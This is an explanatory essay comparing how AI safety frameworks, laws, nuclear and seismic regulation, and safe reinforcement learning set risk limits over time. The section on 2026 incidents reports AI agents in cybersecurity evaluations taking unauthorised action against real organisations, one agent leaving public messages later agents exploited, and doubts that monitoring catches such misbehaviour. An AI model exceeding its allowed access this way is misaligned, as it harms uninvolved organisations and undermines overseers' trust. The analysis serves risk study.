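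Google DeepMind also uses capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical level and, for some levels, before large-scale internal use. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to retest its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). The three-month interval determined when to retest and did not affect how much risk was acceptable between tests.

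The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk for their models and decide whether the risk is acceptable before they put a model on the market. They must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They also estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or words, but the code doesn't set a common period over which to estimate the probability. Signatories must also forecast when their models will be capable enough to reach the next tier.

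California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and review their safety framework every year. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

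The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that the model causes or materially enables in certain ways. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

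| Framework or law | What it judges | When an assessment is due | Period over which risk is totalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA commercial crew | One mission | Before flight | 210 days |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The company's models on the coverage date | Every 3–6 months, plus off-cycle analyses | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model's capability level and safeguards | Before release or after a major change | None stated |
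| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model's capability level and safeguards | Before launch and some internal uses | None stated |
| EU Code of Practice | A model's risk tiers | Before sale, then at least every 6 months for top models | None stated |
| California SB 53 | Harm from a single incident | With each new model; internal use every 3 months by default | None stated |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Harm a model causes or enables | Before release, with a yearly review of the safety plan | None stated |

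Only NASA's limit has both a probability and a period. All the AI frameworks and laws specify when someone must assess the risk, but none specifies how much time the assessment covers. A legislator can reasonably leave this to the developer while methods are immature, but two developers could then comply with the same rule and use the same word for very different total risks.

SB 53's "single incident" wording also excludes harm that adds up across separate events. Suppose a model carries out 1,000 unrelated cyberattacks in a year, each causing $5 million in damage. The total is $5 billion, but no single attack reaches the $1 billion threshold. Thirty separate incidents with ten deaths each would not qualify either. A slow harm with no identifiable incident, such as a gradual loss of human control over important decisions, may also fall outside the definition.

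There is a case for SB 53's single-incident wording. An incident has a date and a cause, so investigators can establish what happened and which model was involved, and other laws deal with ordinary fraud and theft. Much also depends on what counts as one incident, since a regulator might treat all 1,000 attacks as one if a single flaw led to them. Anthropic's own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense of the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, rather than SB 53's definition, which Anthropic handles in a separate compliance framework.

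### Why capability thresholds have no probability or period

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, and that is only one ingredient of the risk. Take Anthropic's threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. The yearly hazard from such a model is roughly

attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × share of those that succeed

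With invented figures of 20 attempts a year and 5% and 1% for the other two factors, the hazard is 0.01 a year. The chance of at least one attack is 0.5% over six months and 9.5% over ten years. If the number of attempts triples, the hazard triples too, even though the model has crossed no new threshold. Capability tests mostly provide evidence about the last factor, while the number of attempts depends on people the developer doesn't know.

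Some thresholds contain numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research staff at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years' worth happens in one, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. The year measures the pace of research, and Anthropic does not assign a probability of disaster to reaching that pace.

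Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need. When it dropped fixed tests in 2024, it argued that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a safety margin should be. The company now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. It concedes that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and says outside bodies should ideally decide.

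Critics object to that flexibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that the company can change the policy at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust. After the August report, he predicted that a developer whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would rewrite the threshold or find another way around it. He would rather companies honoured a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance. He accepts that they may relax a rule on good evidence, but thinks the bar should be much higher than it is, especially when a decision is pending.

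A numerical limit would not remove the problem, since a developer could adjust its estimates instead of its threshold, but it would make the adjustment easier to see. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, and a figure such as 0.3% would suggest knowledge that doesn't exist. Developers have a weaker case for leaving out the period, because they can state it without that knowledge. "Low, for the models now in use, until the next report" is no more precise about the chance of disaster than "low", but an outsider can tell when the rating has expired.

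## The case for judging the total over a lifetime, a fleet or a series of models

People bear the combined risk from all the systems and releases they are exposed to. In the running example, about forty successive 90-day agents would each pass the 1% limit over ten years, yet the chance of a disaster in that decade would still be 31%. Similarly, if a hundred independent systems run side by side and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. On the third view, the acceptance limit should apply to this total, because a limit on each system can't keep the total low unless somebody also limits the number of systems.

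The argument is strongest for harm to bystanders. An airline passenger can decide whether to accept the risk of each flight. Someone who lives downwind of several reactors, or whose bank, hospital and employer all run AI agents, bears a combined risk without having chosen any part of it.

### The world's reactors taken together

Nuclear regulators mostly set limits for one reactor at a time. Their usual measure is the core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel. The US regulator uses 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one in 10,000, as a benchmark. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended the same target for existing plants and 10⁻⁵ for new ones. A reactor exactly at the first limit has a 0.6% chance of core damage over 60 years. But the world has about 440 power reactors, so the whole fleet would have

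440 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.044 events a year, or one in about 23 years

Over 60 years, the chance of at least one event would be 93%. If every reactor met the stricter target of 10⁻⁵, the fleet would average one event in about 230 years, and the 60-year chance would be 23%.

Modern reactor risk assessment has included this calculation from the start. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) quotes a 1975 US government study that estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The study multiplied this by the 100 reactors expected in the country by about 1980, which gave a chance of one in 200 each year.

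After the Fukushima accident of 2011, several researchers compared such estimates with the accident record. Rose and Sweeting counted four core melts at power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years, treating the three at Fukushima as one event because the same earthquake and tsunami caused them. That is one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, nearly three times the 10⁻⁴ benchmark. At that rate, a fleet of 443 reactors would be expected to have about three core melts in 25 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.7.

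Four core melts are a small sample. If the true rate had been the regulators' benchmark of one in 10,000, the chance of four or more would still have been about 6%. At the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000, the chance would have been 0.7%. The record is therefore strong evidence against applying the 1975 estimate to the whole world, but only weak evidence that the fleet as a whole exceeded the benchmark.

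The count also depends on the definition. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three or five events, depending on whether Fukushima counts once or three times. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, include partial core melts and count ten.

A fleet total can measure damage as well as events. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, estimated the cost of 174 nuclear accidents and found a 50% chance of one at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. A later article, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, put the period at 60 to 150 years for a fleet of 388 reactors. The median cost of the larger accidents fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the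 damage in the dataset. The cost of a typical accident is therefore a poor guide to total damage, which depends heavily on the worst accident.

### The reply that reactors differ and improve

Expected core-damage events can be added across a fleet whether or not the reactors are alike. If half of 440 reactors had a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year and the other half 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, the fleet would average 0.044 events a year, the same as if every reactor had a frequency of 10⁻⁴. Some nuclear experts object that each reactor is unique, so a worldwide average describes none of them. This is a good reason not to use the average for a particular plant, but it doesn't make the fleet total wrong.

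A more serious objection is that reactors improve over time, so a forecast based on old accidents may describe reactors that no longer exist. If the rate is constant, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's data give 6.7 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years, or one every three and a half years for 433 reactors. When they let the rate fall steadily over time, their estimate for 2011, from the same accidents, is about 20 times lower, at 0.32 per 10,000 reactor-years, or one every 72 years.

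Other evidence suggests a smaller improvement, at least for accidents in general. Rose and Sweeting tested two lists that include lesser accidents. They found no significant learning in one. In the other, the accident rate fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, a factor of 2.5, while operating experience grew about 150-fold. Wheatley and colleagues found that the rate of costly events fell until around the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and has since been roughly flat. The rate of core melts may have fallen faster than that of lesser accidents, but there have been too few melts to tell. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, from Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR), limits its forecast to the period in which the fleet still resembles today's.

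Totals are also easy to exaggerate. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque criticise a 2011 French newspaper article that divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years and multiplied by 143 European reactors and 30 years. The article presented the result, 1.22, as a probability of more than 100%, but it is an expected number of accidents. On the article's own assumptions, the chance of at least one accident would be 71%, which is still very high but ignores any improvement in safety.

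A fleet limit could rule out a new reactor only because it was built later, even if it was as safe as the existing ones and replaced a coal plant that did more harm. If the world accepted one core melt per century, each of 440 reactors could have a core-damage frequency of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, but if the fleet tripled, that allowance would shrink to 0.8 × 10⁻⁵. Someone who judges by the total can reply that the benefits may justify a higher limit, but that somebody should then decide to raise it. Under a limit per reactor, the total rises with each new plant without anyone making that decision.

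### Earthquakes over the life of a building

US building codes use a total over 50 years, roughly the working life of a building. Until the late 1990s, they were mostly concerned with the level of shaking that a site had a 10% chance of exceeding in that time. With a constant yearly hazard λ,

1 − exp(−50λ) = 0.10, so λ = −ln(0.90)/50 ≈ 1/475

Engineers call 475 years the return period, the average time between earthquakes that shake the site at least that hard. The 1997 national design provisions, followed by the 2000 International Building Code, switched to shaking with a 2% chance in 50 years. The same formula gives a return period of 2,475 years for this.

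This change cut the tolerated probability from 10% to 2% over the same 50-year horizon, which raised the return period from 475 to 2,475 years. The code writers could have specified the same level of shaking by keeping the 10% tolerance and lengthening the horizon to 261 years. The new code is stricter, but it is not a clean example of the effect of a longer horizon.

The change affected some places much more than others. Large earthquakes are frequent enough in coastal California that the 475-year level already reflects them. Memphis lies near the New Madrid seismic zone, which produced several very large earthquakes in the winter of 1811–12. Such earthquakes are centuries apart there, so the 475-year level largely left them out. In coastal California, the 2,475-year shaking is typically about 1.5 times as strong as the 475-year shaking. Elsewhere in the country it is about 2 to 5 times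 as strong, with Memphis towards the upper end.

The new code required engineers to design for two thirds of the 2,475-year shaking, because its writers judged that ordinary buildings could withstand about 1.5 times their design level before collapsing. Requirements changed little in coastal California, where the 2,475-year shaking is about 1.5 times the old design level. Where it is four times the old level, the required design level rises to about 2.7 times the old one. Memphis had looked far safer than California over the shorter return period, but now had to meet broadly similar requirements.

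In 2003 the seismologist Seth Stein and colleagues questioned whether making new buildings in Memphis more earthquake-resistant was worth the money. Most of the buildings would never need the extra strength in their lifetime, and the critics argued that nobody had shown that the benefits exceeded the cost. The city might save more lives by spending the money on something else. Arthur Frankel of the US Geological Survey defended the hazard estimates, partly because shaking travels farther through the older, harder crust of the central United States. The two sides also disagreed about how much the stronger buildings would cost.

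The critics are right about a typical building, but one large earthquake would shake the whole city at once. The owner of a single building faces a small chance of a loss, while the city faces a small chance of thousands of losses on the same day. Since 2010, the national design standard has set a probability and a period for the harm itself, generally aiming for a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years.

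### Counts and rates in the 2026 AI incidents

The AI incidents of 2026 show how much a rate and a count can differ. Anthropic's first review found one incident of unauthorised access to real systems per 47,000 runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that four separate runs affected the same organisation, so the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500, which is twice the rate per incident.

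The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covers far fewer runs. Testers ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

| Test | What the denominator counts | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 141,006 runs with possible internet access | 6 | 0.004% |
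| AISI, all models | 122 runs of one challenge, with internet access deliberately on | 10 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 43 of those runs | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 of those runs | 1 | 2.9% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 of those runs | 0 | 0% |

The overall AISI rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the counts are much closer, at ten for AISI and six for Anthropic. In Anthropic's review, models entered the systems of three organisations. This was no less serious for those organisations because the rate was low and 99.996% of about 141,000 runs were free of such incidents. At one incident per 47,000 runs, a programme of that size has a 95% chance of at least one. To bring that chance down to 1%, Anthropic would need a rate of about one in 14 million runs.

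The counts have grown since July. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, which brought the number of runs involved to seven. That incident was not among the 141,006 runs in the first review, so dividing four incidents by that number would give a meaningless rate. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added several kinds of less severe action on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Whether these belong in the total depends on how serious an event must be to count.

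Any such count is a minimum. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and the first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. thezvi sees this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour.

Neither rate is suitable for predicting a total in ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. Its ten runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

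### Successive releases and several developers

Suppose each of ten successive models has a 1% chance of causing a disaster while it is in service. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

The chance of disaster depends on the assumption that the models fail independently. If one inherited flaw would make all ten models fail or none, the chance of any disaster is only 1%. If the failures could never coincide, it is 10%. The expected number of failures is 0.1 in every case, so a shared flaw makes disaster less likely but means that all ten models fail if it happens. When a developer carries a safety argument over from one model to the next, as Anthropic did from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, any mistake in the argument carries over too.

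If each 1% is the chance of disaster given that no earlier model has caused one, the 9.6% is exact even when the models share flaws and their risks are not independent. An assessor who updates the estimate before every release should be using that conditional figure. If the 1% mainly reflects doubt about one fact that all the models share, 9.6% would overstate the risk.

If four developers each make ten releases and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 33%. Keeping the total risk for all forty releases at 1% would require limiting the risk of each to about one in 4,000.

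Developers' risks are probably not independent, however. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside company, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* connects that company to breaches at three AI labs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why Mythos 5 attacked real targets in the AISI test. It found that faulty reasoning was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but that models from other developers showed similar results. Shared weaknesses would bring the chance of at least one disaster below 33%, but make it more likely that several developers' systems fail at the same time.

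A total also needs an end date, because with any constant hazard the probability of the event approaches certainty over a long enough period. This problem is greatest for extinction over centuries. A building or a reactor has a working life that suggests an end date, but a series of AI models has no obvious end, so whoever sets the limit has to choose a number of years or releases.

It is also unclear who could enforce such a limit. If one of the four developers eliminated its own risk and the other three changed nothing, the total would fall only from 33% to 26%. Each developer can control only its own releases, so a limit on the total needs a regulator that covers all four developers, or an agreement among them.

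## How safe reinforcement learning turns each view into a constraint

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Training gradually changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that it collects more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm, which the designer has to write as a formula. To do so, the designer must specify which steps count towards the limit and how much, whereas risk assessors can call a risk "low" in a report without giving a period.

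The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping the cost within a limit. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write the limit, and the table gives simple versions of the main ones. H is now the number of steps in an episode rather than the cumulative hazard, c_h is the cost of step h, and E and P are the average and the probability over everything that might happen under a given policy.

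| Constraint | Formula | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at every step | E[c_h] ≤ ξ for every h | The chance that any given step is unsafe |
| Expected cost per episode | E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ d | The average number of unsafe steps |
| Discounted expected cost | E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d | The same, with less weight on later steps |
| Joint chance constraint | P(c_h = 1 for at least one h) ≤ δ | The chance that anything goes wrong in the run |
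| Safety with probability one | P(c_h = 0 for every h) = 1 | Any unsafe step at all |

A constraint that sets a limit at every step expresses the rate view. The expected cost constraint and the joint chance constraint apply to a whole run, whose length is set by the horizon H. A run can be one conversation, one deployment or a long series of models. Someone who judges by the lifetime total can use the same formulas with a much larger H.

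### Which constraints imply which

Safety with probability one implies all the others, whatever their limits. Wachi and colleagues mention planetary exploration and medical treatment as uses for limits this strict. They note that agents trained under such limits usually earn less reward. If a random disturbance can always push the agent into danger, no policy will satisfy the constraint.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps per episode implies a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode has any unsafe step, with the same number. Every episode with an unsafe step adds at least 1 to the total count, so the average count per episode can't be smaller than the share of episodes with an unsafe step. The converse does not hold. If a robot has a 1% chance of straying into a hazardous area and, once there, takes 100 steps to get out, the chance of at least one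 unsafe step is 1%, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 1.

The implication is useful only when the cost limit is well below 1, but researchers often set it much higher. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) uses a budget of 25 per episode. A policy could meet that budget on average by incurring no cost in nine of every ten episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth. The paper evaluates one trained policy per task over 40 episodes and picks out the four with the highest cost. In the navigation tasks, violations in these episodes accumulated over substantial parts of the run.

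A joint chance constraint of δ implies a limit of δ at every step, since the probability that a given step is unsafe can't exceed the probability that any step in the run is. An undiscounted limit on expected cost implies the discounted one, because discounting only reduces the weight of later costs. Neither implication holds in reverse, so a per-step or discounted limit that looks strict can still allow a large total risk.

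### Boole's inequality and the limit per step

Training algorithms handle sums of costs easily. The chance that anything goes wrong in a run is harder, because whether the run has already failed depends on its whole history. The traditional solution is Boole's inequality. For two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

Adding the steps of a run one at a time in the same way gives

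P(any step unsafe) ≤ P(step 1 unsafe) + P(step 2 unsafe) + … + P(step H unsafe)

If each term on the right is at most δ/H, the sum is at most δ. To keep the chance of failure over 1,000 steps to at most 1%, a designer can allow 0.001% per step. Unlike the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, this bound doesn't require the steps to be independent. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, prove a version in which only the average risk per step has to be at most δ/H. An agent can then take more risk on a difficult stretch and less elsewhere, much as a regulator might divide a risk budget among deployments.

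This adds more caution when unsafe steps cluster. If steps are independent, a 0.001% chance of an unsafe step gives a 0.995% chance of failure over 1,000 steps, which is nearly all of the 1% allowance. If unsafe steps come in stretches of 100, the same rate per step gives only a 0.01% chance of failure, so the rule is a hundred times stricter than the designer intended.

Designers sometimes accept this because the exact constraint is hard to train on. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) wanted to limit the chance of any violation during an episode for a humanoid robot and a small drone. Using that constraint directly tended to stall learning, possibly because a single pass or fail per episode gives the algorithm little to learn from. They instead used a per-step cost based on δ/H.

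Forgetting to divide by H is far more dangerous. A limit of 0.1% at every step sounds strict, but if the steps are independent, the chance of failure over 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

If unsafe steps are not independent, the share of runs with at least one could be anywhere from 0.1%, when they all fall in the same few runs, to 100%, when no run has more than one.

### Discounting as a random stopping time

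Many algorithms multiply the cost of each later step by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so that a step with t others before it has weight γᵗ. Paternain and colleagues discuss why this is equivalent to a run of random length. Suppose the run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. It then reaches a step with t others before it with probability γᵗ, so its average total cost is exactly the discounted sum. The average length of the run is

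1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

The discount factor γ for the safety cost sets the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999.

A limit on discounted cost can miss late failures when the real system keeps running. At γ = 0.99, a failure at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004. A policy that is safe until step 1,000 and then certain to fail would have a discounted cost of about 0.004% and easily pass a 1% limit.

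Wachi and colleagues show that limiting the total harm in an episode is equivalent to limiting the harm at each step to whatever remains of the budget. With discounting, the remaining budget after each step is the previous budget minus the harm done in that step, all divided by the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, the budget of an agent that does no harm therefore doubles every 69 steps. After 1,000 safe steps, the agent may do about 23,000 times as much harm as the original budget allowed.

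A discounted limit can still protect a run of a chosen length if it is strict enough. Paternain and colleagues argue that every step up to time T has a weight of at least γᵀ, so if the discounted sum of the unsafe probabilities is at most δγᵀ, the undiscounted sum up to time T is at most δ. By Boole's inequality, the probability of any failure by time T is then also at most δ, though the guarantee doesn't extend past T. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% over 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99 requires a discounted limit of about 0.0000004.

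In practice, the choice of γ may have more to do with training than with safety. Mestres and colleagues discounted the safety cost because it worked better in their experiments. Their humanoid makes 50 decisions a second in ten-second episodes, or 500 steps per episode. By their formula, a 1% limit on the chance of failure would weaken to 1.3% at γ = 0.999 and to 30% at γ = 0.99 in the worst case, when all the danger comes at the end of the episode. A designer can restore the original guarantee by tightening the limit on each step by the same factor.

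Discounting is a fair way to model a system that really might stop at any moment. Used this way, it doesn't assume that later harm matters less, whereas discounting the welfare of future people does. The discount factor has to match how long the system is expected to run. The agent in the running example does a million tasks a day, so γ = 0.99 per task would imply that it runs for about nine seconds on average. An average of 90 days requires γ ≈ 0.99999999. The discounted chance of disaster is then 0.9%, the same as for a fixed 90 days.

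### Two policies that swap places

Suppose policy A has a 2% chance of failing at the first step and no risk afterwards. Policy B has a 0.01% chance of failing at each step. In both cases the run ends at the first failure. After n steps, A's chance of having failed is still 2%, while B's is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which first exceeds 2% at step 203.

With discounting, A still scores 2%, because a failure at the first step has full weight. B survives t steps and then fails with probability 0.0001 × 0.9999ᵗ. Multiplying this by γᵗ and adding up over all t gives

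0.0001/(1 − 0.9999γ)

| Method of judging | Policy A | Policy B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 2% | 1.0% | B |
| 1,000 steps | 2% | 9.5% | A |
| 10,000 steps | 2% | 63% | A |
| Endless run, γ = 0.99 | 2% | 1.0% | B |
| Endless run, γ = 0.999 | 2% | 9.1% | A |

At γ = 0.99, B appears twice as safe as A, although it is nearly five times as likely to fail over 1,000 steps. The ranking of A and B reverses at γ ≈ 0.995, which corresponds to an average run of 204 steps. For runs of fixed length, it reverses at almost exactly the same number of steps.

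Under a limit of 0.1% at every step, B passes and A fails at any horizon, because A's first step exceeds the limit. That result is right for a job of 50 steps but wrong for one of 5,000, so the designer can't judge it without knowing how long the agent will run.

### Staying safe for ever

An endless run without discounting is the extreme case of judging by the total. Suppose a policy's hazard never falls below a fixed ε > 0 per step. Its chance of surviving n steps is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, however small ε is. Such a policy can't meet a joint chance constraint over an endless run unless the constraint allows a 100% chance of failure.

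An agent can meet the constraint if its hazard falls quickly enough. Policy A has a 98% chance of staying safe forever. An agent whose hazard starts at 1% and halves at every step would also have at least a 98% chance, because its hazards add up to 2%.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, found a way to solve this endless problem without Boole's inequality. They divide failures according to when the first one occurs:

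P(ever unsafe) = P(first unsafe at step 1) + P(first unsafe at step 2) + …

A run can have only one first failure, so adding up the probability of a first failure at each step gives the exact probability that the run fails, even if unsafe steps cluster. The algorithm tracks whether the run has been safe so far and penalizes only the first unsafe step. It raises this penalty while the risk is above the limit and lowers it while the risk is below. The method discounts future task rewards but not future failures.

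They tested it on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting a rectangular obstacle, while random disturbances pushed it off course. The constraint allowed a 10% chance of ever hitting the obstacle. From one starting point on the far side, the vehicle hit it in 4.5% of 200 simulated runs of about 30 steps. With another method, which repeatedly planned six steps ahead using 25 random samples of the disturbances, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 17% of runs. More samples would have made that method safer but slower, and it already needed an average of 2.94 seconds per decision, compared with 0.01 seconds for the new method.

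Results from other starting points were less consistent. Of 185 points around the obstacle, each tested with 500 runs, 168 met the 10% limit. Another 11 had failure rates between 10% and 20%, and the remaining six had rates up to 71%. The mathematical guarantee applies to the exact solution, but the vehicle followed a neural network's approximation of it. Cordiano and colleagues suggest that approximation errors or too little training data may explain the failures.

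This task is also unusually well suited to a risk limit with an infinite time horizon. The disturbances have a maximum size and the target is three units from the obstacle, so a vehicle that has settled near the target is practically out of danger. Like policy A, it faces nearly all of its risk early. An agent that keeps receiving new and possibly dangerous requests has no comparable safe state.

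The experiment also showed that when only the first failure counted, the vehicle ignored the obstacle after hitting it once. Further collisions added no penalty, so it took the route that minimized its remaining penalties. Counting only the first failure makes sense if that failure is a disaster that ends everything, but it would be a bad rule for an agent that returns to service after each failure.

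*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) limits the probability that the total discounted cost of an endless run exceeds a threshold. Discounting allows a finite run to replace the endless one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the steps after about the 920th can add at most 0.01 to the total. The algorithm subtracts this amount from the threshold and checks only the earlier steps. So although the paper calls the problem infinite-horizon, its effective horizon at this discount factor is about 920 steps.

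They also found that the data needed for such a guarantee grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so a horizon ten times as long takes about ten times as much data. Halving the safety margin takes about four times as much. Their upper and lower bounds agree apart from logarithmic factors, so no algorithm could do much better under the same conditions, which include a limit on how many next states each action can lead to.

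Lu and Yi tested their method on a simulated power grid with 14 connection points and a battery, where the chance of excessive overload on the lines had to stay within 15%. The comparison method instead limited the expected overload, strictly enough to guarantee the same 15%. With 5,000 samples for each combination of state and action, Lu and Yi's method chose the best safe policy of its type in all 60 trials. The comparison method could not certify any policy with up to 10,000 samples. With a million, it came within 0.2% of the best reward, so the main benefit of limiting the probability directly was that it needed less data.

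### The finished policy and the whole of training

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes during training. These harm nobody in a simulator, but on real roads or with real patients they can cause damage that a limit on the finished policy leaves out. The results can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the time horizon starts when training begins or when it ends.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early attempt to measure safety both during and after training. In its simulated environments, robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei reported the finished policy's average cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps.

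They compared several algorithms across 18 environments, scaling the results so that PPO, a common algorithm with no safety limit, scored 1 on each measure. A version of PPO with a safety limit finished with an excess cost of only 0.026, but its cost rate over training was 0.245. The gap is partly because excess cost includes only the cost above the limit, while the cost rate includes all of it. The constrained version also earned only 0.24 times as much reward as standard PPO.

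Ray and colleagues preferred a rate to a total because it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. They acknowledged that a very long run could have a low rate despite bad behaviour at the start. Suppose one agent trains for a million steps, of which 2% are unsafe. Another does the same and then trains for nine million more, of which 0.1% are unsafe. The second agent's cost rate is 0.29%, about a seventh of the first agent's, but it has taken 29,000 unsafe steps instead of 20,000, which would matter to anyone near the robot during training.

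Newer benchmarks differ in how they report this:

- *CRAX* (2026) reports how far the cost exceeded the limit on average during training, as a fraction of the limit. In one task with a simulated humanoid, all methods but one exceeded the limit during training, although all of them met it at the end.
- *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), which trains agents on a series of changing tasks, reports the total cost of training for each task alongside the final reward.
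- *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which covers industrial planning problems, plots the cost per episode throughout training and separately reports the finished policy's average cost over ten episodes.

The measure in *CRAX* does not reward staying well below the limit, and it uses the cost of evaluation episodes at different points in training. Ray and colleagues wanted a measure based on everything the agent did during training, because that is when the harm would occur.

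Offline reinforcement learning avoids the problem by training on a fixed set of recorded data, without letting the agent act. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the standard test for such methods, which counts a policy as safe if its average cost over the evaluation episodes is within the limit. Training adds no new risk, though collecting the data may have been risky.

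Some algorithms aim to keep the agent safe throughout training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy the agent tries will meet the limit on expected cost. An individual run can still exceed the limit, because the guarantee applies to each policy's average cost.

Mestres and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for their robots, in which the chance of a breach grows with the number of times the algorithm updates the policy. If each update has a 0.01% chance of breaking the guarantee, the total chance over 1,000 updates is at most 10%, by Boole's inequality. Keeping the total to 0.01% would require a chance of 0.00001% per update. In their formula, this takes at most about 65% more simulated runs per update, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the required confidence. Their experiments used fewer runs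 than the theory requires, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them, but the humanoid still committed violations in far fewer training episodes than one trained without a safety limit.

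## Whether the risk keeps adding up as a system runs

Most of the long-run totals so far treat each day, task or release as a new chance of failure. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, once argued in the same way. If running an AI system for one month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, he reasoned, then running it for five years has a chance of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

He later corrected himself. The calculation works if the system faces a new 5% risk every month. But the 5% may instead reflect uncertainty about whether the system is dangerous at all. If there is a 95% chance that it is completely safe and a 5% chance that it destroys the world on its first day, the risk is 5% after a month and still 5% after five years.

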